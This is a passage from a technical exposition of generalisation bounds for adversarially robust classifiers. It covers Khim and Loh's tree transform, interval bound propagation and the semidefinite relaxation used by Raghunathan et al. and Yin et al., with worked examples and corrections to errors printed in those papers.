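To vary the dimension, they set $\lambda=0$ and made two more versions of the data. The version with $d=196$ replaces each two-by-two patch of pixels with values $a_1,\dots,a_4$ by a single pixel of value $\sqrt{a_1^2+a_2^2+a_3^2+a_4^2}$. The version with $d=3{,}136$ replaces each pixel of value $a$ by four pixels of value $a/2$. Both changes preserve the Euclidean norm of every image, so the norm of the data can't explain differences in the gap. The gap increased with the dimension. For a fixed Euclidean limit $W=1$ on the weights, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $n=1{,}000$,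 the extra term in the binary bound would be 0.044, 0.089 and 0.18 for $d=196$, $784$ and $3{,}136$. But the experiment did not fix the norm of the weights, so it supports the prediction that the gap grows with the dimension but doesn't confirm the rate.

"Dimension" here means the number of pixels, and enlarging the images increases it without adding information. A classifier that gave a pixel the weight $w$ can give each of its four copies the weight $w/2$. Its scores and the Euclidean norm of its weights stay the same, but their 1-norm doubles, and so does the harm the attack can do. Giving the copies unequal weights with the same sum never reduces that harm. Robust training on the enlarged images at $\varepsilon$ is therefore the same problem as robust training on the originals at $2\varepsilon$. The problem is harder only because a limit of $\varepsilon$ on each pixel allows a larger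 total change when there are more pixels.

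## Khim and Loh: the tree transform for deep networks

Only the first layer of a deep network computes a linear function of the input, and the worst perturbation of a linear function has a formula. Khim and Loh use this to handle networks of any depth by moving the adversary's minimisation down through the network, one layer at a time, until it acts on the first layer alone. They call the result the tree transform. Its margin is never higher than the true worst-case margin, so its loss is an upper surrogate for the adversarial loss.

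### Pushing the minimum down to the first layer

Take the network from the discussion of peeling, $f(x)=W_l\,\rho(W_{l-1}\,\rho(\cdots\rho(W_1x)\cdots))$, where $\rho$ can now be any increasing activation function. Suppose the label is $+1$, so the adversary wants the lowest possible score. Let $v_j$ be the output weight of unit $j$ in the last hidden layer, and let $h_j(x)$ be the value that enters this unit before the activation. Then $f(x)=\sum_jv_j\,\rho(h_j(x))$, and

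$$\min_{x'}\sum_jv_j\,\rho(h_j(x'))\;\ge\;\sum_j\min_{x^{(j)}}v_j\,\rho(h_j(x^{(j)})),$$

where $x'$ and every $x^{(j)}$ lie within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. On the left, the adversary must choose one perturbed input for all the hidden units. On the right, each unit has its own. The right-hand side cannot be larger, because the adversary could still choose the same input for every unit.

The next step moves each minimum inside the activation function. Since $\rho$ is increasing,

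$$\min_{x^{(j)}}v_j\,\rho(h_j(x^{(j)}))=\begin{cases}v_j\,\rho\big(\min h_j(x^{(j)})\big)&\text{if }v_j\ge0,\\[2pt]v_j\,\rho\big(\max h_j(x^{(j)})\big)&\text{if }v_j<0.\end{cases}$$

This step is exact for monotone activations but fails for others. Suppose $\rho(u)=|u|$, $v_j=1$ and the adversary can move $h_j$ anywhere between $-0.05$ and $0.15$. The smallest value of $|h_j|$ is 0, but the formula gives $|-0.05|=0.05$, which is too high to be a lower bound on the score.

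Each $h_j$ is a weighted sum of the units one layer down, so the same two steps apply to its minimum or maximum. A negative weight swaps the minimum and maximum. After the last repetition, the adversary faces a separate linear problem for each path through the network, where a path consists of one unit from each hidden layer. If the path starts at a first-layer unit with weight vector $a_j$, the lowest and highest values of $a_j\cdot x'$ are $a_j\cdot x-\varepsilon\|a_j\|_q$ and $a_j\cdot x+\varepsilon\|a_j\|_q$. The signs of the weights further up the path determine which one applies.

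For two hidden layers, with $W$ as the matrix between them, the transform for either label is

$$Tf(x,y)=\sum_kv_k\,\rho\Big(\sum_jW_{kj}\,\rho\big(a_j\cdot x-y\,\mathrm{sgn}(v_kW_{kj})\,\varepsilon\|a_j\|_q\big)\Big).$$

With two units in each hidden layer, there are four paths and four separately perturbed inputs. Khim and Loh draw this network with a separate copy of the lower layers for each path, and the drawing is a tree. In general, the number of paths is the product of the hidden-layer widths. (Their printed formula for this number starts and ends one layer too high.)

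Their Proposition 3 states that, for a loss that never increases as the margin rises,

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ell(f(x'),y)=\ell(\Psi f(x,y),y)\le\ell(Tf(x,y),y),$$

where $\Psi f$ is the supremum transform, the exact worst score. The layer-by-layer argument shows that $y\,Tf(x,y)\le y\,\Psi f(x,y)$. The monotone loss then turns a lower margin into a loss that is at least as high. Monotonicity of the activations therefore gives the comparison of margins, and monotonicity of the loss carries it over to the losses.

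### One input that moves in two directions

The inequality can be strict even for a network with one input and two hidden units. Let $f(x)=\mathrm{relu}(x)-0.5\,\mathrm{relu}(x)$, with $x=1$, label $+1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$. The clean margin is 0.5. The worst perturbation moves the input to 0.9, which reduces the margin to $0.9-0.45=0.45$. The tree transform uses 0.9 for the first unit but 1.1 for the second, because the second has a negative output weight, and this gives a margin of $0.9-0.55=0.35$. The hinge loss is therefore 0.5 on the clean input, 0.55 under the real attack and 0.65 under the transform, which overestimates the adversarial loss by 0.1.

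No input can be both 0.9 and 1.1. If the second output weight were $-1$ instead of $-0.5$, the network would output 0 for every input, so no attack could change its score. The transform would still lower the score to $-0.2$.

The slack has two sources, conflicting signs further up the network and first-layer units with different worst directions. In $\mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{relu}(x_1-x_2)$, both output weights are positive, but the first unit falls fastest when $x_2$ decreases and the second when $x_2$ increases. While both units are active, the function equals $2x_1$, and an attack with $p=\infty$ can lower it by $2\varepsilon$, whereas the tree transform lowers it by $4\varepsilon$.

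The transform is exact for $p=\infty$ if no weight above the first layer is negative and no input coordinate has a positive weight in one first-layer unit and a negative weight in another, because the same perturbation is then worst on every path.

Slack can grow quickly with depth. *Bridging the Gap* (2024), a later paper on robust generalisation, objects that pushing the maximisation through each layer multiplies the slack. This happens in a simple family of networks where every hidden layer maps a pair $(a,b)$ to $\mathrm{relu}(a+b)$ and $\mathrm{relu}(a-b)$, and the output is the first unit of the last hidden layer. For the input $(3,1)$ with label $+1$, $p=\infty$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, all the units stay active, and the scores are as follows.

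| Hidden layers | Clean score | Score after the worst attack | Score after the tree transform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 12 | 11.6 | 10.4 |
| 6 | 24 | 23.2 | 17.6 |
| 8 | 48 | 46.4 | 22.4 |

Two layers together double both inputs, so each additional pair of layers doubles the drop in the score that a real attack can cause. The transform's estimate of that drop quadruples with each pair, because the transform adds the absolute values of the weights and does not account for the cancellation between $a+b$ and $a-b$. With eight hidden layers, its estimate is 16 times the actual drop.

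### Why peeling works again

Peeling fails for the adversarial loss because the worst-case perturbation depends on all the weights. In the tree transform, the weights above the first layer affect the perturbation only through a sign, so Khim and Loh can follow the proof of Golowich and colleagues almost unchanged.

That proof places the Rademacher sum inside an exponential. For any $\lambda>0$, Jensen's inequality gives

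$$n\,\mathfrak R_S(T\mathcal F)\le\frac1\lambda\log\mathbb E_\sigma\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\exp\Big(\lambda\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,Tf(x_i,y_i)\Big).$$

To remove the output layer, write $u_{ik}$ for the value that enters unit $k$ of the last hidden layer on example $i$, after the transform. Then

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\sum_kv_k\,\rho(u_{ik})\le\|v\|_1\,\max_k\Big|\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,\rho(u_{ik})\Big|.$$

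The maximum selects one unit and its branch of the tree. Dropping the absolute value introduces a factor of 2 inside the expectation, and contraction then removes $\rho$. This requires $\rho$ to have Lipschitz constant 1 and $\rho(0)=0$, as ReLU and tanh do. The same step removes each layer below.

After $l-1$ steps, a factor of $2^{l-1}$ has built up inside the logarithm and a single path remains. It ends at some first-layer unit $a_j$, and apart from the norms of the layers already removed, its contribution to the exponent is

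$$a_j\cdot\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_ix_i\;-\;s\,\varepsilon\|a_j\|_q\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_iy_i,$$

where $s$ is the sign of the product of the weights along the path. This is the expression for a linear classifier, except for $s$. Since $s$ can depend on the random signs, the proof replaces the last sum by its absolute value, which is at most $\sqrt n$ on average. The factor of one half in the linear bound disappears, because the weights can make the adversary's term contribute whichever sign the random sum has.

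Golowich and colleagues give two versions of the argument. The better-known one limits the Frobenius norm of every layer. Khim and Loh adapt the other, which limits the 1-norm of each row of weights and so replaces a sum over units with a maximum. In its original form, this version adds the logarithm of the input dimension to the depth under the square root. Khim and Loh avoid that term by switching to Euclidean norms at the first layer.

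### Norms, depth and width in the bound

Let $\alpha_j$ limit the infinity-operator norm of $W_j$, which is the largest 1-norm of any of its rows. For the first layer, let $M_F$ limit the Frobenius norm and $M_q$ the largest $q$-norm of a row. If the inputs have Euclidean norm at most $B$, Lemma 2 of Khim and Loh states that

$$\mathfrak R_S(T\mathcal F)\le\Big(\prod_{j=2}^l\alpha_j\Big)\big(M_FB+\varepsilon M_q\big)\frac{\sqrt{2(l-1)\log2}+1}{\sqrt n}.$$

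Khim and Loh write the product over all $l$ layers and then divide by $\alpha_1$, so $\alpha_1$ cancels. Their "depth" $d$ is the number of hidden layers, which is $l-1$ here.

The product measures how much the upper layers can amplify a change in the first layer's output. The term $M_FB$ comes from the clean inputs. The term $\varepsilon M_q$ comes from the adversary and uses the same dual exponent as the linear bound. The square root of the depth comes from the factor $2^{l-1}$ inside the logarithm. Setting $\varepsilon=0$ gives an ordinary non-adversarial bound, so the adversary raises the complexity bound by the fraction $\varepsilon M_q/(M_FB)$ at any depth.

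This square root is only part of the dependence on depth, because the product grows exponentially with depth if every $\alpha_j$ is above 1. Golowich and colleagues say that keeping such products constant in their own bounds is quite restrictive in practice.

Width does not appear explicitly in the bound, but the norms can depend on it. If a unit has 1,000 incoming weights drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with variance $1/1000$, their absolute values sum to about 25. Three such layers above the first contribute a factor of about 16,000. The Frobenius norm of the first layer can also grow with the square root of the number of units. The proof uses the Euclidean norm of only one row at a time, so replacing $M_F$ with the largest Euclidean norm of a row would avoid this last dependence.

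In an example on MNIST, the network has two hidden layers, the first with 100 units, $\alpha_2=\alpha_3=1$, and every first-layer row has 1-norm and Euclidean norm at most 1. With $n=60{,}000$, $B=28$, $p=\infty$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, twice the complexity bound is about 0.61 with the row norm, of which the adversary accounts for 0.002. The Frobenius norm of this layer can be as large as 10, and using it at that value raises this figure to about 6.1, which makes the bound vacuous.

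### The risk bound

Corollary 2 inserts the estimate into the Rademacher bound. For a monotone loss with values between 0 and 1 and Lipschitz constant 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every network in the class satisfies

$$\tilde R(f)\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(Tf(x_i,y_i),y_i)+2\Big(\prod_{j=2}^l\alpha_j\Big)\big(M_FB+\varepsilon M_q\big)\frac{\sqrt{2(l-1)\log2}+1}{\sqrt n}+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

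Khim and Loh print an equality between $\tilde R(f)$ and the expected value of $\ell(Tf(x,y),y)$ at the start of this chain. That equality holds for linear classifiers, but for networks Proposition 3 gives only "at most". In the one-input example, the two hinge losses are 0.55 and 0.65. The mistake does not affect the final bound, which Xiao and colleagues correctly describe as an upper bound on the robust population risk. (Whether it controls the robust generalisation gap is a separate matter, because the average on the right is not the robust empirical risk.)

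Khim and Loh conclude that generalisation under attack "should not be impossibly difficult" for binary classification, because the adversary adds only a small term to the complexity of the transformed class. The slack in the bound comes from the first average, which does not shrink as $n$ grows. A network like those in the table could resist every attack on its training data and still have a large transformed loss, which would make the bound on its robust risk poor even with unlimited data.

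### Clean loss plus a penalty

A second form of Corollary 2 separates the clean loss from the effect of the attack, as in the linear case. It uses the cross-entropy loss, which for a binary classifier with margin $m$ is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. The bound replaces the average transformed loss with

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(f(x_i),y_i)\;+\;\varepsilon\,\max_j\|a_j\|_q\prod_{k=2}^l\|W_k\|_\infty\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac1{1+e^{m_i}},$$

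where $m_i=y_i\,Tf(x_i,y_i)$ is the margin of training example $i$ after the transform.

The coefficient of the last average is an upper bound on how far the transform can move the score. The perturbation changes the input to first-layer unit $j$ by at most $\varepsilon\|a_j\|_q$. Activations with Lipschitz constant 1 do not enlarge this change, and layer $k$ multiplies it by at most $\|W_k\|_\infty$. The fraction $1/(1+e^{m_i})$ is the absolute slope of the loss at the transformed margin. Because the loss is convex, it increases by at most this slope times the drop in the margin. The slope is 0.05 at a transformed margin of 3, 0.5 at 0, and 0.95 at $-3$, so examples that the transformed network classifies correctly and confidently add little to the penalty.

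In the one-input example, the clean loss is 0.474, the adversarial loss is 0.493 and the transformed loss is 0.533. The penalty coefficient is $0.1\times1.5=0.15$, and the clean loss plus the penalty is 0.536, slightly more than the transformed loss. The gap is larger at $x=-1$, where both units stay off for every allowed perturbation. Neither the attack nor the transform changes the score there, but the penalty still adds 0.075.

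As with the hinge loss, the proof covers only the cross-entropy loss capped at 1. Khim and Loh also define the loss with base-2 logarithms but use the slope for natural logarithms. In base 2, the capped loss equals 1 whenever the margin is zero or negative, so it bounds the 0-1 loss and therefore the error rate, but the penalty and the complexity term need an extra factor of $1/\log2$, about 1.44. With natural logarithms, the loss at margin zero is only 0.69, so it does not bound the 0-1 loss.

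### More classes and regression

With $K$ classes, Khim and Loh apply the tree transform to each score separately, and the factor multiplying the complexity changes from 2 to $8K/\gamma$, as it does for linear classifiers. With ten classes and $\gamma=1$, the complexity term in the MNIST calculation rises from 0.61 to about 24.

In regression, the loss is not monotone in the prediction, so the adversary may gain by pushing the prediction either up or down. Khim and Loh handle $|f(x)-y|^k$, capped at $c^k$, by computing the transform for both directions. The values $Tf(x,+1)$ and $Tf(x,-1)$ bound the prediction from below and above, and the surrogate is the larger of the losses at these two values. For $k\ge1$, the factor of 2 becomes $4kc^{k-1}$. The extra factor of 2 comes from treating the two directions separately, and $kc^{k-1}$ is the Lipschitz constant of the capped loss. The confidence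 term grows by a factor of $c^k$. If the one-input network is used to predict a target of 0.5 at $x=1$, an attack can move the prediction between 0.45 and 0.55, while the transform gives bounds of 0.35 and 0.65. The worst squared error under attack is 0.0025, and the surrogate is 0.0225, nine times as large.

### Computing the transform

The bound suggests training by choosing the network with the lowest average transformed loss. Khim and Loh state this as an algorithm but consider it impractical beyond small networks because, by their count, each evaluation of $Tf$ requires one perturbation per path. A network with two hidden layers of 512 units has 262,144 paths, and one with three such layers has about 134 million.

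Khim and Loh suggest restricting the network to reduce this computation. One can fix the signs of the weights in some layers, replace the norm of every first-layer row by a common limit $c_q$, and arrange the weights so that many paths share a perturbation. In their example, all the weights up to the last hidden layer are non-negative, and that layer has two units, one with a non-negative output weight and one with a non-positive output weight. This leaves only two perturbations, $+\varepsilon c_q$ and $-\varepsilon c_q$, and the rest of the computation is ordinary matrix multiplication. However, the optimisation problem becomes constrained, and the restricted class of networks may be too limited to classify well. Khim and Loh leave the experiments to future work.

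The cost is in fact much lower, even without these restrictions. A path's perturbation depends only on its first-layer unit and on one sign, so paths that meet at a unit need only two values there, the lowest and the highest. Two numbers per unit therefore determine $Tf$ exactly. In the first layer they are $a_j\cdot x\pm\varepsilon\|a_j\|_q$. After that, one applies $\rho$ to both ends of each interval and passes the intervals through the next matrix. If $\mu$ is the vector of their midpoints and $\tau$ the vector of their half-widths, the new ones are

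$$\mu'=W\mu,\qquad \tau'=|W|\,\tau,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. At the output, the lower end is $Tf(x,+1)$ and the upper end is $Tf(x,-1)$. In the one-input example, both hidden units have the interval from 0.9 to 1.1, and the output has midpoint 0.5 and half-width $1.5\times0.1=0.15$, which gives 0.35 at the lower end as before.

For attacks with $p=\infty$, this recursion is interval bound propagation, a method for certifying robustness. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) developed it for training in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They put its computation at about two forward passes through the network, and their largest CIFAR-10 model had 230,000 hidden units. Their training loss uses the same worst-case scores as the multiclass tree transform, so they were in effect minimising Khim and Loh's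 surrogate together with the clean loss.

Gowal and colleagues found that applying the method naively made training unstable, so they raised $\varepsilon$ gradually from zero while shifting weight from the clean loss to the worst-case loss. They also note that the intervals can be very loose for networks trained in other ways. They tighten the intervals at the last layer by subtracting the weight vectors of two classes and then bounding the difference, rather than bounding each class's score separately. For a linear classifier, this gives the exact attacked margin, which Khim and Loh's separate transforms do not.

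### Khim and Loh's comparison with the semidefinite relaxation

At about the same time, Yin and colleagues built a different upper surrogate, which uses a semidefinite program (SDP) to bound the harm an attack can do. It covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and attacks with $p=\infty$, whereas the tree transform allows any depth, any attack norm and more activations. Yin and colleagues considered the two methods not directly comparable because they rest on different ideas. In an appendix, Khim and Loh set out to prove that neither surrogate is always smaller.

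Their test network has three inputs, two hidden units with weights $(1,2,3)$ and $(10,20,30)$, and three classes. The first class's score is the sum of the hidden units, and the other two scores are $-a$ and $-b$ times that sum, with $0<a<b$. At an input $(t,t,t)$ with $t>\varepsilon$, where the first class is correct, the tree transform lowers the margin by $66(1+a)\varepsilon$. A real attack can achieve exactly this reduction by lowering all three inputs by $\varepsilon$, which is the worst change for every path. The SDP surrogate subtracts $132\max\{1,b\}\,\varepsilon$, since it uses the largest value over all classes. With $a=0.5$ and $b=10$, the reductions are $99\varepsilon$ and $1{,}320\varepsilon$. The third class makes the SDP surrogate far too pessimistic, even though the second class is the closer rival.

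For the opposite case, Khim and Loh take $a=0.5$ and $b=0.6$ in the same network and calculate an SDP reduction of $79.2\varepsilon$, below the tree's $99\varepsilon$. They multiply 132 by $b$, which is correct only when $b$ is at least 1. The first class has the largest value here, so the reduction is $132\varepsilon$ and the tree transform is still better. An upper surrogate also cannot give a reduction below $99\varepsilon$, because a real attack achieves $99\varepsilon$.

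A different network shows that their conclusion is still correct. Suppose the correct class has score $\mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{relu}(x_1-x_2)$ and a second class has the negative of that score. At the input $(3,1)$ with $\varepsilon=0.1$, a real attack lowers the margin from 12 to 11.6. The tree transform gives 11.2, and the semidefinite program gives about 11.52. The tree transform allows $x_2$ to move in opposite directions for the two hidden units, while the semidefinite program keeps part of the link between them.

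## Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett: a semidefinite relaxation for one hidden layer

The semidefinite program in that comparison comes from *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018). It computes an upper bound on how steeply the network's output can change at any input, which certifies robustness without a search for the worst perturbation. Yin and colleagues used this bound to define a surrogate adversarial loss, then bounded the Rademacher complexity of that loss. Because the bound on steepness is the same at every input for a given network, the part of the proof that deals with the adversary is almost as simple as for linear classifiers.

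### From the gradient to a semidefinite program

Consider a network $f(x)=\sum_jv_j\,\rho(a_j\cdot x)$ with $d$ inputs and $m$ hidden units, where $\rho$ is the ReLU, $a_j$ is row $j$ of the first-layer matrix $W$, and $v$ contains the output weights. Suppose the label is $+1$, so the adversary wants to lower $f$. Between a clean input $x$ and an allowed input $x'$, the output changes by the integral of the gradient along the line that joins them. Every point on this line is also an allowed input, so Hölder's inequality gives

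$$f(x)-f(x')\le\varepsilon\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|\nabla f(z)\|_1.$$

For a linear classifier, the gradient is $w$ everywhere, and the right-hand side equals the worst case exactly. For a network, the inequality uses the largest gradient in the whole allowed region, because the gradient at $x$ alone does not bound the worst case. Raghunathan and colleagues point out that some defences make the gradient small at the training points while the function curves sharply nearby.

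That maximum has no formula either, but its structure is simple. A ReLU has slope 1 when its input is positive and slope 0 when it is negative, so the gradient is $\sum_js_jv_ja_j$, where $s_j$ records whether unit $j$ is on. Raghunathan and colleagues let each $s_j$ take any value between 0 and 1, whether or not an allowed input produces that activation pattern. They also write the 1-norm as a maximum over signs $t$. Together, these steps bound the gradient by

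$$G(v,W)=\max_{s\in[0,1]^m,\;t\in[-1,1]^d}t^\top W^\top\mathrm{diag}(v)\,s=\max_{s\in[-1,1]^m,\;t\in[-1,1]^d}\tfrac12\,t^\top W^\top\mathrm{diag}(v)(\mathbf 1+s),$$

where the second form rescales $s$ so that all the variables have the same range. The clean input $x$ no longer appears.

Computing $G$ is still difficult. The maximum lies at a corner of the cube, where every variable is $+1$ or $-1$, and the number of corners grows exponentially. The problem resembles MAXCUT, the NP-hard problem of splitting a graph into two parts with as many edges between them as possible. Goemans and Williamson had found a good semidefinite relaxation of MAXCUT, and Raghunathan and colleagues apply the same idea. They put 1, $t$ and $s$ into one vector $u$ and replace the products of its entries with a matrix $P=uu^\top$. The objective is linear in $P$. The matrix is positive semidefinite, has diagonal entries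 of at most 1, and has rank one. Without the rank condition, the problem becomes convex:

$$\hat G(v,W)=\frac14\max_{P\succeq0,\;\mathrm{diag}(P)\le1}\langle Q(v,W),P\rangle.$$

Here $\langle Q,P\rangle$ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, and $Q$ contains the coefficients of the bilinear form. Since $\hat G\ge G$, the output can fall by at most $\varepsilon\hat G$.

Dropping the rank condition amounts to replacing each number in $u$ with a vector of length at most 1, and each product with an inner product. Vectors can sometimes do better than signs. For $\mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{relu}(x_1-x_2)$, the bilinear form is

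$$\tfrac12\big[2t_1+(t_1+t_2)s_1+(t_1-t_2)s_2\big].$$

Signs can raise it to 2, which is also the largest drop per unit of $\varepsilon$ that a real attack can cause. Vectors can raise it to $1+\sqrt2$, about 2.41. Grothendieck's inequality guarantees that $\hat G$ is less than $1.79\,G$. The slack from the earlier steps has no such limit. For example, the network $\mathrm{relu}(x)-\mathrm{relu}(x)$ outputs 0 everywhere, but $G=1$ because the relaxation can switch on one unit without the other.

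### The one-input example and an error in the matrix

For $f(x)=\mathrm{relu}(x)-0.5\,\mathrm{relu}(x)$, both entries of $W$ are 1 and $v=(1,-0.5)$, so the bilinear form is

$$\tfrac12\,t\big[(1+s_1)-0.5(1+s_2)\big].$$

Its maximum is 1, at $t=1$, $s_1=1$ and $s_2=-1$. The semidefinite program gives the same value, because the absolute values of the coefficients add up to 1. At $x=1$ with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the clean margin is 0.5, so the certified margin is 0.40. The true worst-case margin is 0.45, and the tree transform gives 0.35. The certified margin is lower than the true one because the maximum has the first unit on and the second off, which is impossible when both units compute the same function.

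At $x=-1$, where the tree transform is exact, the semidefinite bound still allows a change of 0.1.

These values follow from the bilinear form, but the matrix printed in both papers represents a different one. With rows and columns in the order 1, $t$, $s$, the correct matrix is

$$Q(v,W)=\begin{bmatrix}0&v^\top W&0\\W^\top v&0&W^\top\mathrm{diag}(v)\\0&\mathrm{diag}(v)W&0\end{bmatrix}.$$

Raghunathan and colleagues instead print

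$$\begin{bmatrix}0&0&\mathbf 1^\top W^\top\mathrm{diag}(v)\\0&0&W^\top\mathrm{diag}(v)\\\mathrm{diag}(v)W\mathbf 1&\mathrm{diag}(v)W&0\end{bmatrix},$$

and Yin and colleagues copy it into their Theorem 7. This matrix corresponds to $\frac12(\mathbf 1+t)^\top W^\top\mathrm{diag}(v)\,s$, which shifts $t$ instead of $s$.

In the one-input example, the printed matrix gives 1.5 instead of 1, and the certified margin falls to 0.35. That bound is still valid, but the printed matrix gives invalid bounds for other networks. One example is $f(x)=\mathrm{relu}(x_1-x_2)$ at the input $(3,1)$ with $\varepsilon=0.1$, where an attack can lower the output from 2 to 1.8. The correct matrix gives a lower bound of exactly 1.8, but the printed matrix gives 1.9, so Theorem 7 is false as printed.

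The derivation leading to the matrix in the paper by Raghunathan and colleagues is sound, so putting the blocks in the right places repairs the theorem. Doubling the value from the printed matrix would also give a valid bound, because $G$ is never more than twice the maximum of the shifted form. From here on, $Q$ denotes the correct matrix.

### The surrogate loss of Lemma 1

With $K$ classes, let $v_k$ be the output weights of class $k$. The margin of the true class $y$ over a rival $k$ is a network with output weights $v_y-v_k$, so an attack can lower it by at most $\varepsilon\hat G(v_y-v_k,W)$. This is what Theorem 7 states once the matrix is correct. Yin and colleagues simplify the bound so that it no longer depends on the label. Since $Q$ is linear in $v$,

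$$\hat G(v_y-v_k,W)\le\hat G(v_y,W)+\hat G(v_k,W)\le2\max_j\hat G(v_j,W).$$

(They also take a maximum over the sign of $Q$, but flipping the sign of every $t$ shows that this changes nothing.) Let $M(f(x),y)$ be the clean margin and $\phi_\gamma$ the ramp loss of width $\gamma$. The surrogate of their Lemma 1 is

$$\hat\ell(f(x),y)=\phi_\gamma\Big(M(f(x),y)-2\varepsilon\max_k\hat G(v_k,W)\Big).$$

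This is an upper surrogate because it is never smaller than the robust 0-1 loss. If some allowed perturbation makes the classifier choose a wrong class, the margin at the perturbed input is zero or negative, so the clean margin is no larger than the amount subtracted. The argument of the ramp loss is then at most 0, and the surrogate equals 1. If no allowed perturbation causes an error, the robust 0-1 loss is 0, and the surrogate is never negative. The expected surrogate is therefore at least the robust error rate on new data. Because the ramp loss never increases with the margin, the surrogate is also at least the adversarial ramp loss.

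The simplification makes the surrogate depend on how the classifier is written. Suppose we turn the one-input network into a two-class network. With scores $f/2$ and $-f/2$, the surrogate subtracts 0.1 from the margin, leaving 0.40 as before. With scores $f$ and 0, every margin and prediction is the same, but the surrogate subtracts 0.2, leaving 0.30. For $\gamma=1$, the adversarial ramp loss is 0.55 in both cases, while the surrogate loss is 0.60 in the first and 0.70 in the second. The pairwise certificates of Raghunathan and colleagues avoid this problem because they depend only on the differences $v_y-v_k$. They also avoid the pessimism that the third class caused in Khim and Loh's test network.

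The program has to be solved once per network rather than once per image. For networks with 500 hidden units on MNIST, Raghunathan and colleagues needed about ten minutes for each pair of classes, or around eight hours for all 45. Lemma 1 requires only one program per class.

Solving these programs at every training step would be too slow, so Raghunathan and colleagues trained with the dual problem. For any numbers $c_1,\dots,c_D$, where $D=1+d+m$ is the size of $Q$,

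$$\langle Q,P\rangle=\langle Q-\mathrm{diag}(c),P\rangle+\sum_jc_jP_{jj}\le D\,\lambda^+_{\max}\big(Q-\mathrm{diag}(c)\big)+\sum_j\max\{c_j,0\},$$

where $\lambda^+_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue, or 0 if all eigenvalues are negative. The inequality holds because the diagonal entries of $P$ add up to at most $D$. Every choice of $c$ gives a valid certificate, so one can adjust $c$ together with the weights and compute only a largest eigenvalue at each step.

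Their MNIST network trained in this way had a clean error of 4.2%. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, PGD raised the error to about 16%. If they computed the certificate with the correct matrix, it guaranteed that no attack of this size could raise the error above 35%, so the true robust error lies between these two figures. Certificates for networks trained in other ways were much weaker.

### Theorem 8, term by term

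Write $W_1$ for the first-layer matrix and $W_2$ for the matrix with rows $v_k$. Theorem 8 covers networks that satisfy four limits. The spectral norms, which measure how much each layer can stretch a vector, are at most $s_1$ and $s_2$. The absolute values of all the entries of $W_1$ sum to at most $b_1$. The Euclidean norms of the rows of $W_2$ sum to at most $b_2$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every such network has a robust error rate of at most

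$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb 1\Big\{M(f(x_i),y_i)-2\varepsilon\max_k\hat G(v_k,W_1)\le\gamma\Big\}+\frac2\gamma\Big(A+\frac{2\varepsilon b_1b_2}{\sqrt n}\Big)+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where

$$A=\frac4{n^{3/2}}+\frac{60\log(n)\log(2d_{\max})}{n}\,s_1s_2\Big[\Big(\frac{b_1}{s_1}\Big)^{2/3}+\Big(\frac{b_2}{s_2}\Big)^{2/3}\Big]^{3/2}\|X\|_F.$$

The matrix $X$ contains the training inputs, and $d_{\max}$ is the largest of $d$, $m$ and $K$. Yin and colleagues print $1/\gamma$ instead of $2/\gamma$, but the Rademacher bound doubles the complexity, and their proof does not compensate for the missing factor of 2.

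The average over the training set is the fraction of examples whose clean margin is no larger than the certificate plus the safety margin $\gamma$. Computing it does not require attacking the network. It is at least the fraction of training examples whose margin an adversary could reduce to $\gamma$, and the difference does not disappear with more data.

The quantity $A$ bounds the complexity of the clean margins and does not depend on the adversary. It comes from a covering-number argument by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky. If every input has Euclidean norm at most $B$, then $\|X\|_F$ is at most $B\sqrt n$, and $A$ falls like $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors.

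The term with $\varepsilon$ is the adversary's contribution. After contraction removes the ramp loss, the part of the Rademacher sum that involves the attack is

$$-2\varepsilon\max_k\hat G(v_k,W_1)\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i.$$

The certificate comes out of the sum because it is the same for every example, just as $\varepsilon\|w\|_q$ does for a linear classifier. The expected absolute value of the remaining sum is at most $\sqrt n$. To bound the certificate itself, Yin and colleagues use the fact that no entry of $P$ exceeds 1 in absolute value. The certificate is then at most a quarter of the sum of the absolute entries of $Q$, which is at most $4b_1b_2$. The same limit holds for the misprinted matrix, so the correction leaves the constants in Theorem 8 unchanged. (The argument that saved a factor of one half in the linear bound works here too. With it, the adversary's term is correct even with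 the printed $1/\gamma$, but $A$ still needs the 2.)

The bound is far too large to say anything about MNIST, even with $\varepsilon=0$. Suppose, for simplicity, that all the images have the same Euclidean norm $B$. No margin can exceed $\sqrt2\,s_1s_2B$, so $\gamma$ must be smaller than this, or every training example counts as a failure. We can also assume that $b_1\ge s_1$ and $b_2\ge s_2$, because the spectral norm never exceeds the other two norms. The clean part of the bound, $2A/\gamma$, is then greater than

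$$\frac{240\log(n)\log(2d_{\max})}{\sqrt n}.$$

For 60,000 images with 784 pixels each, this is about 79. Reducing it to 1 would take roughly 1.4 billion images. Theorem 8 is therefore useful mainly for showing how its terms scale.

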